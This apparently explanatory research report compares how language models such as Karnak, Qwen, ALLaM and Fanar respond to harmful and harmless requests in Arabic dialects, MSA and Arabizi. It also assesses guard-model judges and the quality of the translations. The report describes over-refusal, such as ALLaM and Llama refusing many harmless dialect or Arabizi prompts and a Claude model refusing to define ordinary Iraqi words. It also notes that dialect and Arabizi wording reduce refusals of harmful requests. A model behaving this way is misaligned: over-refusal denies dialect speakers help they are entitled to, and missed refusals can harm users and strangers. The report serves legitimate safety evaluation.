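Pairing also narrows the margin of error. The margin on the difference between the MSA and Lebanese weapons prompts is about 7 points with pairs, but would have been about 9 with separate sets of 231. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites research in which pairing made comparisons several times more powerful, so the gain here is modest by comparison.

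A large percentage increase can come from too few changed answers to be statistically significant. ALLaM's unsafe-response rate on suicide and self-harm doubles in Syrian Arabic, from 3.6% to 7.3%, or from four answers to eight. Four answers changed for the worse and none for the better. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all four would go the same way one time in eight. With five changes the probability would still be about 6%, so at least six are needed to reach the usual 5% threshold.

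Resampling does not solve this problem, because when all the observed changes go in one direction, no resample can contain a change in the other, and the interval looks more certain than it should. The interval for the deviation in ALLaM's Syrian self-harm result is 1.5 to 8.1 points, which seems to rule out zero, but Abdelnasser and colleagues rightly decline to interpret it.

Testing three models in five dialects and 11 categories required 165 comparisons. If dialect had no effect, about eight of these would still pass the 5% threshold by chance. The researchers therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. In practice, a result needed a p-value of about 0.006 or less to count as significant.

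Across the 11 named categories, Karnak's answers changed label between MSA and Lebanese for 771 of 4,767 prompts, or about one in six. Of these, 483 became unsafe and 288 became safe, so many of the changes cancelled out in the overall rate. On sexual content, 90 answers changed in each direction, and the unsafe-response rate was 24.1% in both varieties. An unchanged rate therefore does not mean that a model treats the two versions of a request alike. Rewording a request within MSA might also produce some of these changes, so it would be useful to test MSA paraphrases for comparison.

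### The harms behind the averages

Two categories account for many of the largest changes, and those changes vary by model. The table gives unsafe-response rates, including the lowest and highest among the five dialects.

| Model | Category | MSA | Dialects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 | Intellectual property | 3.0% | 17.5–33.1% |
| ALLaM | Intellectual property | 22.9% | 28.3–40.4% |
| Fanar | Intellectual property | 30.1% | 30.7–42.2% |
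| Karnak | Intellectual property | 62.7% | 59.6–63.9% |
| Karnak | Weapons | 42.9% | 50.2–59.3% |
| Fanar | Weapons | 13.0% | 10.4–14.7% |
| ALLaM | Weapons | 19.5% | 7.4–14.3% |

Qwen's increase in unsafe answers about intellectual property is the largest effect in the study. The model gave unsafe answers to about 5 of the 166 prompts in MSA and to between 29 and 55 in the dialects. Based on the published averages, this category accounts for more than half of Qwen's mean Dialect Shift, despite having only 2% of the test's prompts. Unsafe answers about defamation also rose sharply in Moroccan, from 1.7% to 12.1%. Qwen's rate on privacy hardly changed, staying at or below 0.5%.

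ALLaM was somewhat safer in dialect on most subjects, but its results on intellectual property also obscure this in the overall figures. Its unsafe-response rate in this category rose in all five dialects, by an average of 9.8 points, although only the Saudi and Moroccan increases remain significant after the correction. Excluding the category would change ALLaM's Dialect Shift from +0.9 to −0.8 in Moroccan, and its mean shift across the dialects from −0.8 to about −1.8.

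On weapons prompts, which cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and explosives, the rate of unsafe answers changed in opposite directions for two models given the same translations. ALLaM's rate was lower in every dialect than in MSA. It fell most in Egyptian, where 34 answers became safe and only 6 became unsafe. Karnak's rate was already high in MSA and rose in every dialect, reaching 59.3% in Lebanese. Its increases in Syrian and Lebanese remain statistically significant after correction, while those in Egyptian, Saudi and Moroccan are less certain. These opposite results make it hard to argue that dialect in itself weakens refusals about weapons.

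Karnak's shift spans several harm categories, whereas Qwen's is concentrated in intellectual property. Without weapons, Karnak's mean Dialect Shift is still about +3.3. Defamation rose nearly as much as weapons on average. Nonviolent crime rose significantly in four dialects, violent crime in three, and privacy in all five.

Karnak gave unsafe answers to roughly six in ten intellectual property prompts in every variety of Arabic, so dialect made little difference. Abdelnasser and colleagues caution that such a high starting rate left less room for an increase. That may be part of the reason, but the unsafe rate for weapons prompts rose by as much as 16.5 points from a starting rate of 42.9%.

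Fanar's results are more mixed. Its unsafe-response rate on intellectual property rose by 12 points in Saudi and 10 in Lebanese, but by less than 3 in the other dialects. The Saudi increase is significant after correction. On hate, its answers were slightly safer in Saudi than in MSA.

Two models may have a similar Dialect Shift but need different responses from their developers. One might reproduce copyrighted text more readily in Moroccan, which is a legal problem and perhaps reflects a narrow gap in its training. Another might answer more weapons questions in Lebanese, which is more dangerous.

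### Is any dialect consistently worst?

Measured by Dialect Shift, the same request does not consistently draw more harmful answers in dialect than in MSA. Lebanese is the worst dialect for Karnak and Fanar, but ALLaM does better in Lebanese than in MSA. Moroccan is ALLaM's worst dialect, but it is the dialect with the smallest shift for Fanar.

The answer changes if every prompt counts equally. The next table shows the change in the unweighted share of unsafe answers, in percentage points. It covers the 4,767 prompts in the named categories for the three Arabic-centred models, and all 8,270 prompts for Qwen.

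| Model | Egyptian | Lebanese | Syrian | Saudi | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnak | +2.0 | +4.1 | +3.2 | +0.9 | +4.6 |
| Fanar | +0.9 | +0.9 | +1.1 | +0.3 | +1.3 |
| ALLaM | −1.7 | −1.6 | −1.4 | −1.9 | −0.1 |
| Qwen 3.8 | +1.1 | +1.3 | +1.4 | +1.1 | +2.2 |

Now Moroccan has the highest figure for all four models, and Saudi has the lowest, tied with Egyptian for Qwen. This order fits the vocabulary comparison by Altakrori and colleagues, in which Saudi was closest to MSA and Moroccan was farthest.

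Nonviolent crime, which has 857 prompts, accounts for much of the difference. In Moroccan, 142 of Karnak's answers in this category became unsafe and 50 became safe. For Fanar, the counts were 68 and 34. Macro-averaging gives this category the same weight as defamation, which has 116 prompts, and so reduces the effect of these changes on the overall average.

The evidence that Moroccan is the riskiest dialect is suggestive at best. Fanar's Moroccan and Syrian totals differ by only nine prompts, and one of the other guard models rated Moroccan as Qwen's safest variety. The pattern also may not hold for other kinds of harm, since Karnak did worst on weapons in Lebanese. A developer who can test only one dialect has some reason to choose Moroccan, but cannot assume that the others are safer for every purpose.

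### Dialect and the choice of model

Unsafe-response rates differ more between models than between dialects. In MSA, Karnak's average rate is about 14 points higher than ALLaM's and 20 points higher than Qwen's, while the largest Dialect Shift in the study is 5.1 points. Karnak, Fanar and ALLaM also rank in the same order in all six varieties. Fanar's highest average, 13.6% in Lebanese, is well below Karnak's lowest, 21.5% in MSA. A Lebanese speaker who writes to Karnak in dialect would reduce the risk by about 5 points by switching to MSA, and by about 20 points by switching to ALLaM and still writing in Lebanese.

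The team tested two more models in MSA only, and their results widen the range further. The 8-billion-parameter version of Jais 2 averaged 26.1%, and Falcon H1R, a 7-billion-parameter model with Arabic support, averaged 4.5%. Zaghouani and colleagues tested seven models on 500 harmful prompts by native speakers, in MSA and five dialects. The share of unsafe answers also varied widely in relative terms, from 0.2% for Qwen3.6-plus to 4.6% for GPT-4o-mini, but they did not report separate rates for each dialect.

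The relative differences between dialect and MSA can still be large. Karnak's rate of unsafe answers is about a quarter higher in Lebanese than in MSA, and Qwen's rates in dialect are between 2.6 and 4.5 times its MSA rate. Qwen is still safer than the other three models, since even its worst dialect average, 5.9%, is below ALLaM's 7.4% in MSA. But its MSA score understates how often it answers unsafely in dialect. It gives an unsafe answer to about one in 77 harmful requests in MSA, compared with about one in 17 in its worst dialect.

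Model rankings also changed between versions of SalamahBench. In the March version, Fanar averaged about 6% in MSA and ALLaM about 15%. In the September version, Fanar averaged 11.4% and ALLaM 7.4%. Both versions used the same guard model as judge and nearly the same number of prompts, but a different release or different settings could explain the change. Both models' MSA scores changed more between versions than either model's score differed between MSA and any dialect.

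## Do models refuse dialect requests less often?

Four of the five models that Zbib and colleagues tested refused fewer harmful requests in Egyptian and Levantine than in MSA, though for one of the four the drop could be due to chance. The fifth, ALLaM, refused just as many in the dialects as in MSA. It also refused almost three times as many harmless requests in Egyptian as in MSA, which a test of harmful prompts alone would not show.

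The team used 730 prompts. Of these, 210 are harmful, 250 are plainly harmless, and 270 are harmless but sensitive, meaning they touch on subjects or use words that also appear in harmful requests. Each prompt exists in MSA, Egyptian, Levantine, Arabizi and "noisy" Arabic. Translation models produced the Egyptian and Levantine versions, GPT-4o-mini produced the Arabizi, and a script added the noise.

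The team tested five models as released, before trying any extra safety training: ALLaM 7B, the first version of Fanar (9B), Meta's Llama 3 8B, and the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. Qwen3Guard classified each answer as a refusal or not. All five are small models from 2024 and 2025, so the results are a poor guide to the best current systems.

The table gives refusal rates for the 210 harmful prompts (H) and the 520 benign prompts (B), with counts in brackets.

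| Model | Rate | MSA | Egyptian | Levantine | Arabizi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | H | 94.8% (199) | 95.2% (200) | 94.8% (199) | 70.0% (147) |
| | B | 10.8% (56) | 31.3% (163) | 17.1% (89) | 45.0% (234) |
| Fanar | H | 93.3% (196) | 88.1% (185) | 88.1% (185) | 43.8% (92) |
| | B | 5.8% (30) | 7.7% (40) | 5.2% (27) | 3.3% (17) |
| Llama 3 | H | 94.3% (198) | 86.7% (182) | 88.6% (186) | 83.8% (176) |
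| | B | 16.0% (83) | 24.8% (129) | 22.1% (115) | 49.6% (258) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | H | 86.2% (181) | 71.4% (150) | 78.1% (164) | 22.9% (48) |
| | B | 6.0% (31) | 8.3% (43) | 5.8% (30) | 14.6% (76) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | H | 88.6% (186) | 73.8% (155) | 77.1% (162) | 30.0% (63) |
| | B | 4.0% (21) | 7.5% (39) | 5.6% (29) | 8.3% (43) |

On average, the five models did worse on both measures in dialect than in MSA. H falls from 91% in MSA to 83% in Egyptian and 85% in Levantine, and B rises from 8.5% in MSA to 15.9% in Egyptian and 11.2% in Levantine.

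These rates are comparable only within a row, because the choice of prompts can affect them more than the choice of dialect. Fanar, for example, wrongly refuses 5.8% of the harmless MSA prompts here but 28.8% of the harmless prompts in AraSafe, which is also mostly MSA.

### Which differences are clear?

The next table shows how far each rate moved from MSA, in percentage points, with approximate 95% confidence intervals calculated from the counts.

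| Model | H, Egyptian | H, Levantine | B, Egyptian | B, Levantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | +0.5 (−3.7 to 4.6) | 0.0 (−4.3 to 4.3) | +20.6 (15.8 to 25.4) | +6.3 (2.2 to 10.5) |
| Fanar | −5.2 (−10.8 to 0.3) | −5.2 (−10.8 to 0.3) | +1.9 (−1.1 to 5.0) | −0.6 (−3.3 to 2.2) |
| Llama 3 | −7.6 (−13.2 to −2.1) | −5.7 (−11.0 to −0.4) | +8.8 (4.0 to 13.7) | +6.2 (1.4 to 10.9) |
| Qwen2.5-3B | −14.8 (−22.4 to −7.1) | −8.1 (−15.4 to −0.8) | +2.3 (−0.8 to 5.4) | −0.2 (−3.0 to 2.7) |
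| Qwen2.5-7B | −14.8 (−22.1 to −7.4) | −11.4 (−18.6 to −4.3) | +3.5 (0.6 to 6.3) | +1.5 (−1.1 to 4.1) |

Eleven of the 20 intervals exclude zero, and nine of those differences remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction for multiple comparisons. After correction, refusals of harmful requests fell significantly for both Qwen models and Llama in Egyptian, but only for Qwen2.5-7B in Levantine. Wrongful refusals rose significantly for ALLaM and Llama in both dialects, and for Qwen2.5-7B in Egyptian. No model clearly improved on either measure in either dialect.

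The intervals are probably too wide because they treat the MSA and dialect prompts as separate samples. The prompts are paired, but the published results give only totals. Fanar refused 11 fewer harmful prompts in Egyptian than in MSA. This drop may well be real, but the totals can't confirm it because they don't show how many answers switched in each direction. A drop of 11 would be very unlikely to arise by chance if 11 answers switched from refusal to non-refusal and none switched back, but it could easily arise by chance if 25 switched to non-refusal and 14 switched to refusal.

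All five models wrongly refused more harmless prompts in Egyptian than in Levantine, and three of them also refused fewer harmful ones. Distance from MSA probably doesn't explain this, since Altakrori and colleagues found that Egyptian shares more vocabulary with MSA than Syrian, a Levantine dialect, does. The difference may instead come from the two translation models, for example if the Levantine one left more MSA wording in place.

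### Two opposite failures

In MSA, the gap between H and B is 84.0 points for ALLaM and 84.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. In Egyptian, it shrinks to 63.9 and 66.3. Both models are therefore worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones in Egyptian, by similar amounts. ALLaM's gap shrinks because it refuses more harmless requests, while Qwen's shrinks mostly because it refuses fewer harmful ones.

No single refusal rate shows both problems. ALLaM appears to handle Egyptian perfectly well if we look only at H, and Qwen's problem looks slight if we look only at B. Pooling all 730 prompts is even more misleading, because Qwen's total refusals fall only from 207 in MSA to 194 in Egyptian. The 18 extra wrongful refusals partly offset the 31 harmful prompts that it stopped refusing.

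ALLaM's failure is more noticeable to an Egyptian speaker. Someone who asks it ten harmless questions like those in the test can expect about three refusals in Egyptian Arabic and one in MSA. Rewriting the question in MSA would help, but people with little schooling are the least able to do that. They would also find it hard to guess that the wording caused the refusal, and may conclude that the model won't discuss the subject.

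The number of harmful prompts that Qwen didn't refuse more than doubled, from 24 to 55. This failure is easy to overlook because most Qwen users will never send a harmful request. But a harmful answer could hurt a stranger or the user, such as someone in distress who asks about self-harm.

Whether wrongful or missed refusals are worse depends on how common and how serious the harmful requests are. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 Egyptian requests are harmful. At the rates in the test, ALLaM would wrongly refuse about 200 more of the 1,000 requests than if they were in MSA, while Qwen would let through one or two more harmful ones. Over half of the harmless test prompts are sensitive, so the figure of 200 is surely too high for everyday use. Even so, a developer who cares only about missed refusals could subject dialect speakers to many wrongful refusals that mostly go unnoticed.

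Developers sometimes measure how often a model refuses harmful Arabic prompts but not how often it refuses safe ones. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on the successor to the Jais 2 models, tests Arabic refusals on the 1,254 harmful prompts in AraSafe and leaves out the safe ones. It measures over-refusal with XSTest, a set of prompts originally written in English. A model that had come to refuse safe Egyptian Arabic prompts as often as ALLaM does would not score lower on either test.

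The same limitation affects one of the more encouraging results, from SalamahBench, where ALLaM gave slightly fewer unsafe answers in Egyptian than in MSA. The test contains only harmful prompts, so a model that refused more requests of every kind in Egyptian would appear safer. Abdelnasser and colleagues warn that a high refusal rate is not enough to show good alignment. They tested a later ALLaM release, so over-refusal is only a guess at the explanation, but adding harmless Egyptian prompts would be an easy way to check.

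### What sets off a wrongful refusal?

Zbib and colleagues report a single B for sensitive and plain prompts combined, so it isn't clear whether Egyptian wording leads ALLaM to refuse prompts on any subject or only on sensitive ones. If all 163 of its wrongful refusals in Egyptian were on sensitive prompts, it would have refused 60% of the sensitive prompts and none of the plain ones.

*Mizan* tested a compressed version of ALLaM 7B on 190 harmless exam-style items, many in Iraqi dialect, and the model refused none. Colloquial vocabulary alone does not seem to trigger refusals from ALLaM, at least when the task is to pick an answer or extract facts from a letter. The result may not apply to Egyptian dialect or to open questions on medical or legal subjects.

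Claude Fable 5 showed the opposite pattern in that test. The items it refused asked for the meaning of ordinary, harmless Iraqi words, such as *hassa* ("now"), *khosh* ("good") and *jahhal* ("children"). It answered nearly all the other Iraqi comprehension items correctly, so poor knowledge of the dialect is not an obvious explanation. Two related Claude models without the same extra safeguards refused nothing. *Mizan* attributes the refusals to safety training that included too little dialect. This is plausible, but *Mizan* was produced without access to the training data or the filter.

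### Dialect and script are separate problems

Arabizi changed refusal rates much more than either dialect did. Qwen2.5-3B refused 181 harmful prompts in MSA, 150 in Egyptian and 48 in Arabizi. Fanar refused 196, 185 and 92, respectively. All five models refused clearly fewer harmful prompts in Arabizi than in MSA. The smallest drop was Llama's, at 10.5 points, with an interval of 4.6 to 16.4.

Llama had the highest refusal rate of the five models for harmful Arabizi prompts (H = 83.8%), but it also refused half of the harmless ones. ALLaM refused 45% of the harmless prompts. People who usually text in Arabizi would find both models nearly unusable on subjects like those in the test. Fanar refused fewer harmless prompts than these two models, but also fewer harmful ones.

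*Jailbreaking LLMs with Arabic Transliteration and Arabizi* (2024) reported that leading models at the time gave unsafe answers to Arabizi prompts.

Qwen2.5-7B has an H of about 75% on dialect written in Arabic script and 30% on Arabizi. Averaging Egyptian, Levantine and Arabizi gives 60%, which misrepresents both, so it would be a mistake to describe these results as an effect of dialect.

Zbib and colleagues do not specify whether the Arabizi prompts use dialect or MSA wording, so the test doesn't fully separate the effects of wording and script. Either way, script appears to account for most of the change. If the wording is MSA, the change of script lowers Qwen2.5-7B's refusals from 186 to 63. If it is Egyptian, refusals fall from 155 to 63, about three times the drop from MSA to Egyptian. Writing the same Egyptian sentences in both scripts would separate the two effects more cleanly.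 The judge is also less accurate on Arabizi, but not by nearly enough to produce changes of this size.

The noisy prompts complicate the picture for dialect itself. They are in Arabic script, and the aim was to disturb the text, not to change its dialect. Yet they moved the rates about as much as Egyptian did:

| Model | H, Egyptian | H, noisy | B, Egyptian | B, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLaM | 95.2% | 91.9% | 31.3% | 33.8% |
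| Fanar | 88.1% | 86.2% | 7.7% | 8.7% |
| Llama 3 | 86.7% | 89.0% | 24.8% | 30.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 71.4% | 78.6% | 8.3% | 14.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 73.8% | 72.9% | 7.5% | 9.8% |

ALLaM over-refused the most in Egyptian, and it over-refused noisy text just as much. Noise reduced Qwen2.5-7B's refusals of harmful requests about as much as Egyptian did. Perhaps these models respond to any Arabic that looks unlike their safety training data, and dialect is just one common example. The team did not record how the noise-generating script altered the text, so the severity of the noise is hard to judge. Still, a future study that found a dialect effect would be more convincing if it also showed that misspelled MSA had no such effect.

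Research on other languages suggests that models can detect harmful requests without refusing them. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) measured H and B separately in languages with more and less training data. In the languages with less, models often answered harmful requests while continuing to answer harmless ones, even though their internal activity still distinguished the two. Qwen2.5-7B's results in dialect fit this pattern fairly well, but ALLaM's and Llama's do not, because their wrongful refusals rose sharply in Egyptian.

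### A missing refusal is not always a harmful answer

Zbib and colleagues audited 44 failures to refuse and found that 25 of the answers (57%) were plainly harmful, with an uncertainty range of about 42% to 70%. If the same share held for the 31 harmful prompts that Qwen2.5-7B stopped refusing in Egyptian, the model would have given about 18 extra harmful answers, or 24 counting partial refusals that gave away some of the requested content. This is a rough estimate at best, because the 44 answers came from several models and forms of Arabic, and the proportions could differ for one model in one dialect.

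Applying the same share to Arabizi would be riskier, since only ten of the 44 answers were to Arabizi prompts. A model that can't read a message may produce nonsense, which counts against H but helps nobody do harm. *AfriGuard* (Azime, Alabi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten African languages, not including Arabic, and found that models often failed to assist with unsafe requests because their command of the language was poor, without properly refusing. This accidental safety would disappear as the models' language skills improved.

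SalamahBench shows that refusals and harm are only loosely connected. Across all six varieties, Karnak refused 58% of the harmful prompts, Fanar 69% and ALLaM 80%, according to Qwen3Guard's rather error-prone refusal labels. Karnak therefore did not refuse 42%, but only 19.8% of its responses were judged unsafe. Abdelnasser and colleagues tested two other models, the older Fanar 1 and Falcon H1R, in MSA only. Both had an unsafe-response rate of 5.6%, although Fanar 1 refused 82% of the prompts and Falcon H1R 95%. Fanar 1 apparently gave many more responses that were neither refusals nor harmful.

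B has a similar weakness, because it counts any answer to a harmless question as a success. A model that understands Levantine badly could have a low B and still be useless in Levantine. *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, deals with this by sorting answers to harmless prompts into helpful, partial and refused, and grading their quality separately. The Arabic refusal test doesn't measure the helpfulness or quality of answers.

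### Gulf and Maghrebi

Zbib and colleagues did not test any Gulf or Maghrebi dialect, and there appears to be no published H or B for either group. Abdelnasser and colleagues tested models with harmful prompts in Saudi and Moroccan Arabic, but they report refusals only as a total for all six varieties, and they used no harmless prompts, which are needed to calculate B.

Zaghouani and colleagues' dataset includes Moroccan and Algerian prompts written by native speakers, some of them harmless, which would be a good starting point for testing refusals in those dialects. So far they have tested chat models on only 500 harmful prompts, and they counted unsafe answers, not refusals. If that sample followed the proportions of the full dataset, it contained about 45 Moroccan and 20 Algerian prompts, so even a drop in refusals as large as Qwen's in Egyptian would be hard to detect.

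## Can the measured gaps be trusted?

The measured gaps between dialect and MSA depend on the translation models that produced the dialect prompts and the guard models that labelled the answers. Errors in either step could hide a real effect of dialect or create a false one. People have checked samples of the prompts and labels, and their checks support the larger gaps, such as Karnak's, much better than small ones such as Fanar's.

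### Checking the translations

Abdelnasser and colleagues had native speakers compare 120 of SalamahBench's Egyptian prompts with the MSA originals, ten from each of the 12 categories. They scored five qualities from 1 to 5:

| Quality | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Keeps the meaning | 4.99 |
| Keeps the harmful intent as explicit as before | 4.98 |
| Grammar | 4.97 |
| Sounds natural | 4.73 |
| Is really Egyptian, not lightly edited MSA | 4.59 |

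The 120 prompts averaged 4.98 out of 5 for harmful intent. They lost only two or three points in total, so at most one can have been badly softened. Authenticity was the lowest-rated quality, but at least 93% of the prompts still scored 4 or 5 on it.

The audit covers about 1.5% of the Egyptian prompts. It doesn't yet cover the Lebanese, Syrian, Saudi or Moroccan prompts, which the team is still checking. This is a weakness because Karnak's largest shifts were in Lebanese and Moroccan.

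The only evidence on those dialects comes from another model's grades. Before settling on a translation method, the team had Gemini 3.1 Pro grade 500 trial translations, 100 in each dialect, and the chosen method averaged 99 out of 100. But the grader is from the same model family as the translator, Gemini 3.5 Flash, and may miss the same errors. It also didn't separately score authenticity, the quality that people rated lowest in Egyptian.

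Zbib and colleagues used weaker translation models and got somewhat worse results. Two annotators checked 30 prompts in each form and rated 27 of the 30 natural or mostly natural in both Egyptian and Levantine. Because the samples are small, the true share for each dialect could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. One Egyptian prompt and two Levantine prompts were invalid or had changed meaning. The annotators rated fewer prompts natural or mostly natural in Arabizi and noisy Arabic, with 22 of 30 in each.

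### What a bad translation does to a gap

A translation that makes a harmful request harmless lowers both the unsafe-response rate and the refusal rate in that dialect. The same mistake therefore makes the dialect look safer in SalamahBench and more dangerous in the refusal test.

Softened prompts can't explain why Karnak gave more harmful answers in dialect, since they would have lowered that rate, but they could explain some of the missing refusals. If the audit's proportions held for all 210 harmful prompts in the refusal test, about 7 Egyptian and 14 Levantine prompts would be invalid or altered. In the worst case, each of these would have removed one refusal from a model's total. Even after excluding those, Qwen2.5-7B would have refused 24 fewer prompts in Egyptian and 10 fewer in Levantine. But Fanar's total drop in Levantine was only 11 refusals and Llama's was 12, so bad translations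 could account for both.

If a translation stays too close to MSA, the test compares MSA with something very like it, and the measured gap is probably smaller than the one real dialect speakers would encounter. The authenticity scores suggest that SalamahBench has a mild version of this problem in Egyptian.

Awkward wording is harder to deal with, because a model may react to it rather than to the dialect. This is a serious possibility in the refusal test, where noisy text changed refusal rates about as much as Egyptian Arabic did. The obvious remedy is to have native speakers write the prompts.

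### Prompts written by native speakers

For ArabicDialectSafety, Zaghouani and colleagues recruited two writers for each type of harm, after a trial in which candidates wrote ten safe and ten unsafe questions. Four regional teams then spent six weeks writing questions that a real person might ask, first the unsafe ones and then safe counterparts. Each writer checked a teammate's work, and a team leader settled disagreements. Before disagreements were settled, annotators agreed closely on which dialect a prompt was in (kappa 0.91) and whether it was safe (0.88). The dataset contains 24,051 prompts in MSA and Syrian, Egyptian, Algerian, Palestinian and Moroccan Arabic.

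The team gave 500 of the harmful prompts to seven models and used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to judge the answers. GPT-5.2 labelled 60 of the 3,500 answers unsafe, including five of Fanar's (1.0%). The unsafe-response rates for the seven models ranged from 0.2% to 4.6%. These low rates are encouraging, but they do not show whether dialect makes a difference.

The team did not publish separate rates for each dialect, and even those would not settle that, because the prompts are not paired. Zaghouani and colleagues write that they kept the same intent across varieties where possible, but each prompt is tagged only with a harm category, a dialect and a safety label, so nothing links it to a counterpart in another variety. The mix of subjects also varies greatly. Adult content makes up 51% of the harmful prompts in Egyptian Arabic, 39% in MSA and 11% in Syrian, and it is absent from those in Moroccan,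 Algerian and Palestinian.

If a model gave unsafe answers to 6% of adult-content prompts and 1% of all others, whatever the dialect, its unsafe-response rate would be about 3.6% in Egyptian and 1% in Moroccan, because a larger share of the Egyptian prompts involve adult content. Egyptian would look more than three times as risky even though dialect had no effect.

The Syrian team wrote the Syrian, Palestinian and MSA prompts, while other teams wrote the Egyptian, Moroccan and Algerian ones. Comparing MSA with Moroccan therefore also compares two groups of writers, one of which may have written blunter questions. The sample also probably has only about 45 Moroccan prompts, so a single unsafe answer would move the Moroccan rate by more than two percentage points.

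The prompts in SalamahBench are matched but machine-translated, and those in ArabicDialectSafety are natural but not matched. Nobody seems to have published a test in which native speakers of each dialect rewrite the same set of requests in their own words, which would make the prompts both matched and natural.

### How accurate are the judges?

Abdelnasser and colleagues also checked the guard models. Two experts labelled 1,440 answers from Karnak, Fanar and ALLaM, 240 for each language variety used in the prompts, and a third person settled disagreements. The final labels were 610 unsafe and 830 safe. The team compared these with labels from Qwen3Guard, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages. The last column below is calculated from the published results.

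| Judge | Accuracy | Unsafe answers caught | Safe answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.7% | 89.0% | 18% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 65.3% | 23.4% | 4% |
| PolyGuard | 59.0% | 6.7% | 3% |
| Majority of the three | 67.8% | 28.5% | 3% |
| Calling every answer safe | 57.6% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen3Guard is far better than the others. Its accuracy is close to the two experts' agreement rate before the third stepped in (85.8%, kappa 0.71). PolyGuard is barely more accurate than a rule that labels everything safe. The majority vote is worse than Qwen3Guard alone because two weaker models can outvote it.

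The 18% figure overstates how often Qwen3Guard flags safe answers in ordinary use. The team filled about half of the sample with answers that at least one guard had flagged, which brought in many borderline cases. Across the whole benchmark, Qwen3Guard flagged only 4.4% of ALLaM's answers, rightly or wrongly, so it can't have been flagging 18% of the safe ones.

Its false alarms are also concentrated in a few subjects. It wrongly flagged 31 of 87 safe answers on child sexual exploitation and 27 of 87 on sex-related crimes, but only 5 of 57 on weapons and 1 of 77 on defamation. This makes the Karnak result somewhat more credible, because weapons and defamation had the largest average increases in dialect.

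The audit reports accuracy only overall and by harm category, not by Arabic variety. The team could calculate this from its 240 labelled answers per variety.

Zbib and colleagues do report accuracy by form, for a different task. They used a smaller version of Qwen3Guard to label refusals and had people check 300 answers:

| Form | Accuracy on refusals |
|---|---|
| MSA | 90.0% |
| Egyptian | 90.0% |
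| Levantine | 95.0% |
| Noisy Arabic | 87.5% |
| Arabizi | 77.5% |

The judge does not seem to do worse in Egyptian or Levantine than in MSA. But the audit doesn't give the size of each group, and the percentages would fit groups of about 40. With 40 answers, a score of 90% has a margin of error from 77% to 96%, so the judge could be noticeably worse in one variety without this showing in the audit. Arabizi was hard for people too, and the two annotators agreed on only 75% of those answers (kappa 0.49).

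On a balanced part of the audit, the automatic labels gave an H of 82.0% and a B of 16.7%, while the human labels gave 76.7% and 23.3%. The judge made the models look five to seven points better than they were on both measures. If this error is the same in every variety, most of it cancels when one variety's rate is subtracted from another's. SalamahBench's refusal labels are even less reliable, since Qwen3Guard matched the human label on only 72.6% of the 1,440 answers.

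General chat models can be poor judges as well. When Abed and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge their MSA red-team answers, it was right about half the time and caught only about 22% of the unsafe ones. Ashraf and colleagues, using different instructions and answers, had instead found GPT-4o too strict. Fanar's accuracy as a judge also depended on which model had written the answers. It chose the right one of four labels for 66% of Karnak's answers but only 38% of its own. An error rate measured in one study is therefore a poor guide to the same judge's errors in another.

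The low rates in ArabicDialectSafety look less secure for the same reason. A human annotator relabelled 242 of the answers and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 77.7% of them (kappa 0.44). Given the total of 60 flagged answers, those figures imply that the annotator found at least 30 unsafe answers among those GPT-5.2 had passed, around a fifth of the passed answers in the sample. If the same share held for all 3,500, the true unsafe-response rate would be about 20%, compared with the measured 1.7%. The true rate is probably much lower than 20%, because the sample contains far more flagged answers than a random draw would, and the team may have picked other doubtful cases too. But Zaghouani and colleagues are right to call their rates conservative.

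### Changing the judge

The choice of guard can reverse a ranking. These are the unsafe-response rates for the three Arabic-centred models, over all six varieties:

| Judge | ALLaM | Fanar | Karnak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 4.4% | 9.2% | 19.8% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 1.5% | 2.7% | 8.8% |
| PolyGuard | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.8% |

PolyGuard ranks the three models in the opposite order from the other two guards. Abdelnasser and colleagues conclude that ALLaM's first place is robust but that the order of Fanar and Karnak depends on the guard. This seems inconsistent, since the other two guards agree on both points and only PolyGuard differs. PolyGuard misses 93% of unsafe answers, so its ranking is weak evidence against theirs, and Karnak is very likely the least safe of the three models.

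The dialect gap also changes with the judge. The team published rates by variety under every guard for only one model, Qwen 3.8. The table shows the difference from MSA in percentage points, with every prompt counted equally.

| Judge | Egyptian | Lebanese | Syrian | Saudi | Moroccan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | +1.1 | +1.3 | +1.4 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | +0.5 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.6 | +2.7 |
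| PolyGuard | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.5 |

Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard both show an increase in every dialect, with the largest in Moroccan, but they mostly flagged different Moroccan answers. Of the 8,270 answers, Llama Guard 4 flagged about 250 and Qwen3Guard about 300, but at least two of the three guards agreed on only about 75. So Qwen3Guard did not flag at least two-thirds of the answers behind Llama Guard 4's Moroccan figure. Someone needs to read those answers before Moroccan can count as Qwen's worst dialect.

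The human audit included no answers from Qwen 3.8, which has the same developer as Qwen3Guard. Zbib and colleagues checked the refusal labels for bias related to model family. The labels were 86.7% accurate on answers from Qwen models and 90.0% accurate on the rest, a difference that could easily be chance.

### Dialect questions, MSA answers

The two experts noted which variety each of the 1,440 answers was in. Although five-sixths of the prompts were in dialect, 1,418 answers (98.47%) were in MSA. The other 22 were in dialect, 15 of them in Moroccan.

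Earlier work found the same tendency in a milder form. *Palm* (2025), a dataset for testing Arabic models on culture and dialect, reports that 12 models given instructions in dialect answered in MSA about 90% of the time. Robinson and colleagues also found that models wrote pure MSA by default, and suspected that the occasional dialect answer came from the randomness in how models pick words. Abdelnasser and colleagues turned that randomness off, which may be why they saw even less dialect.

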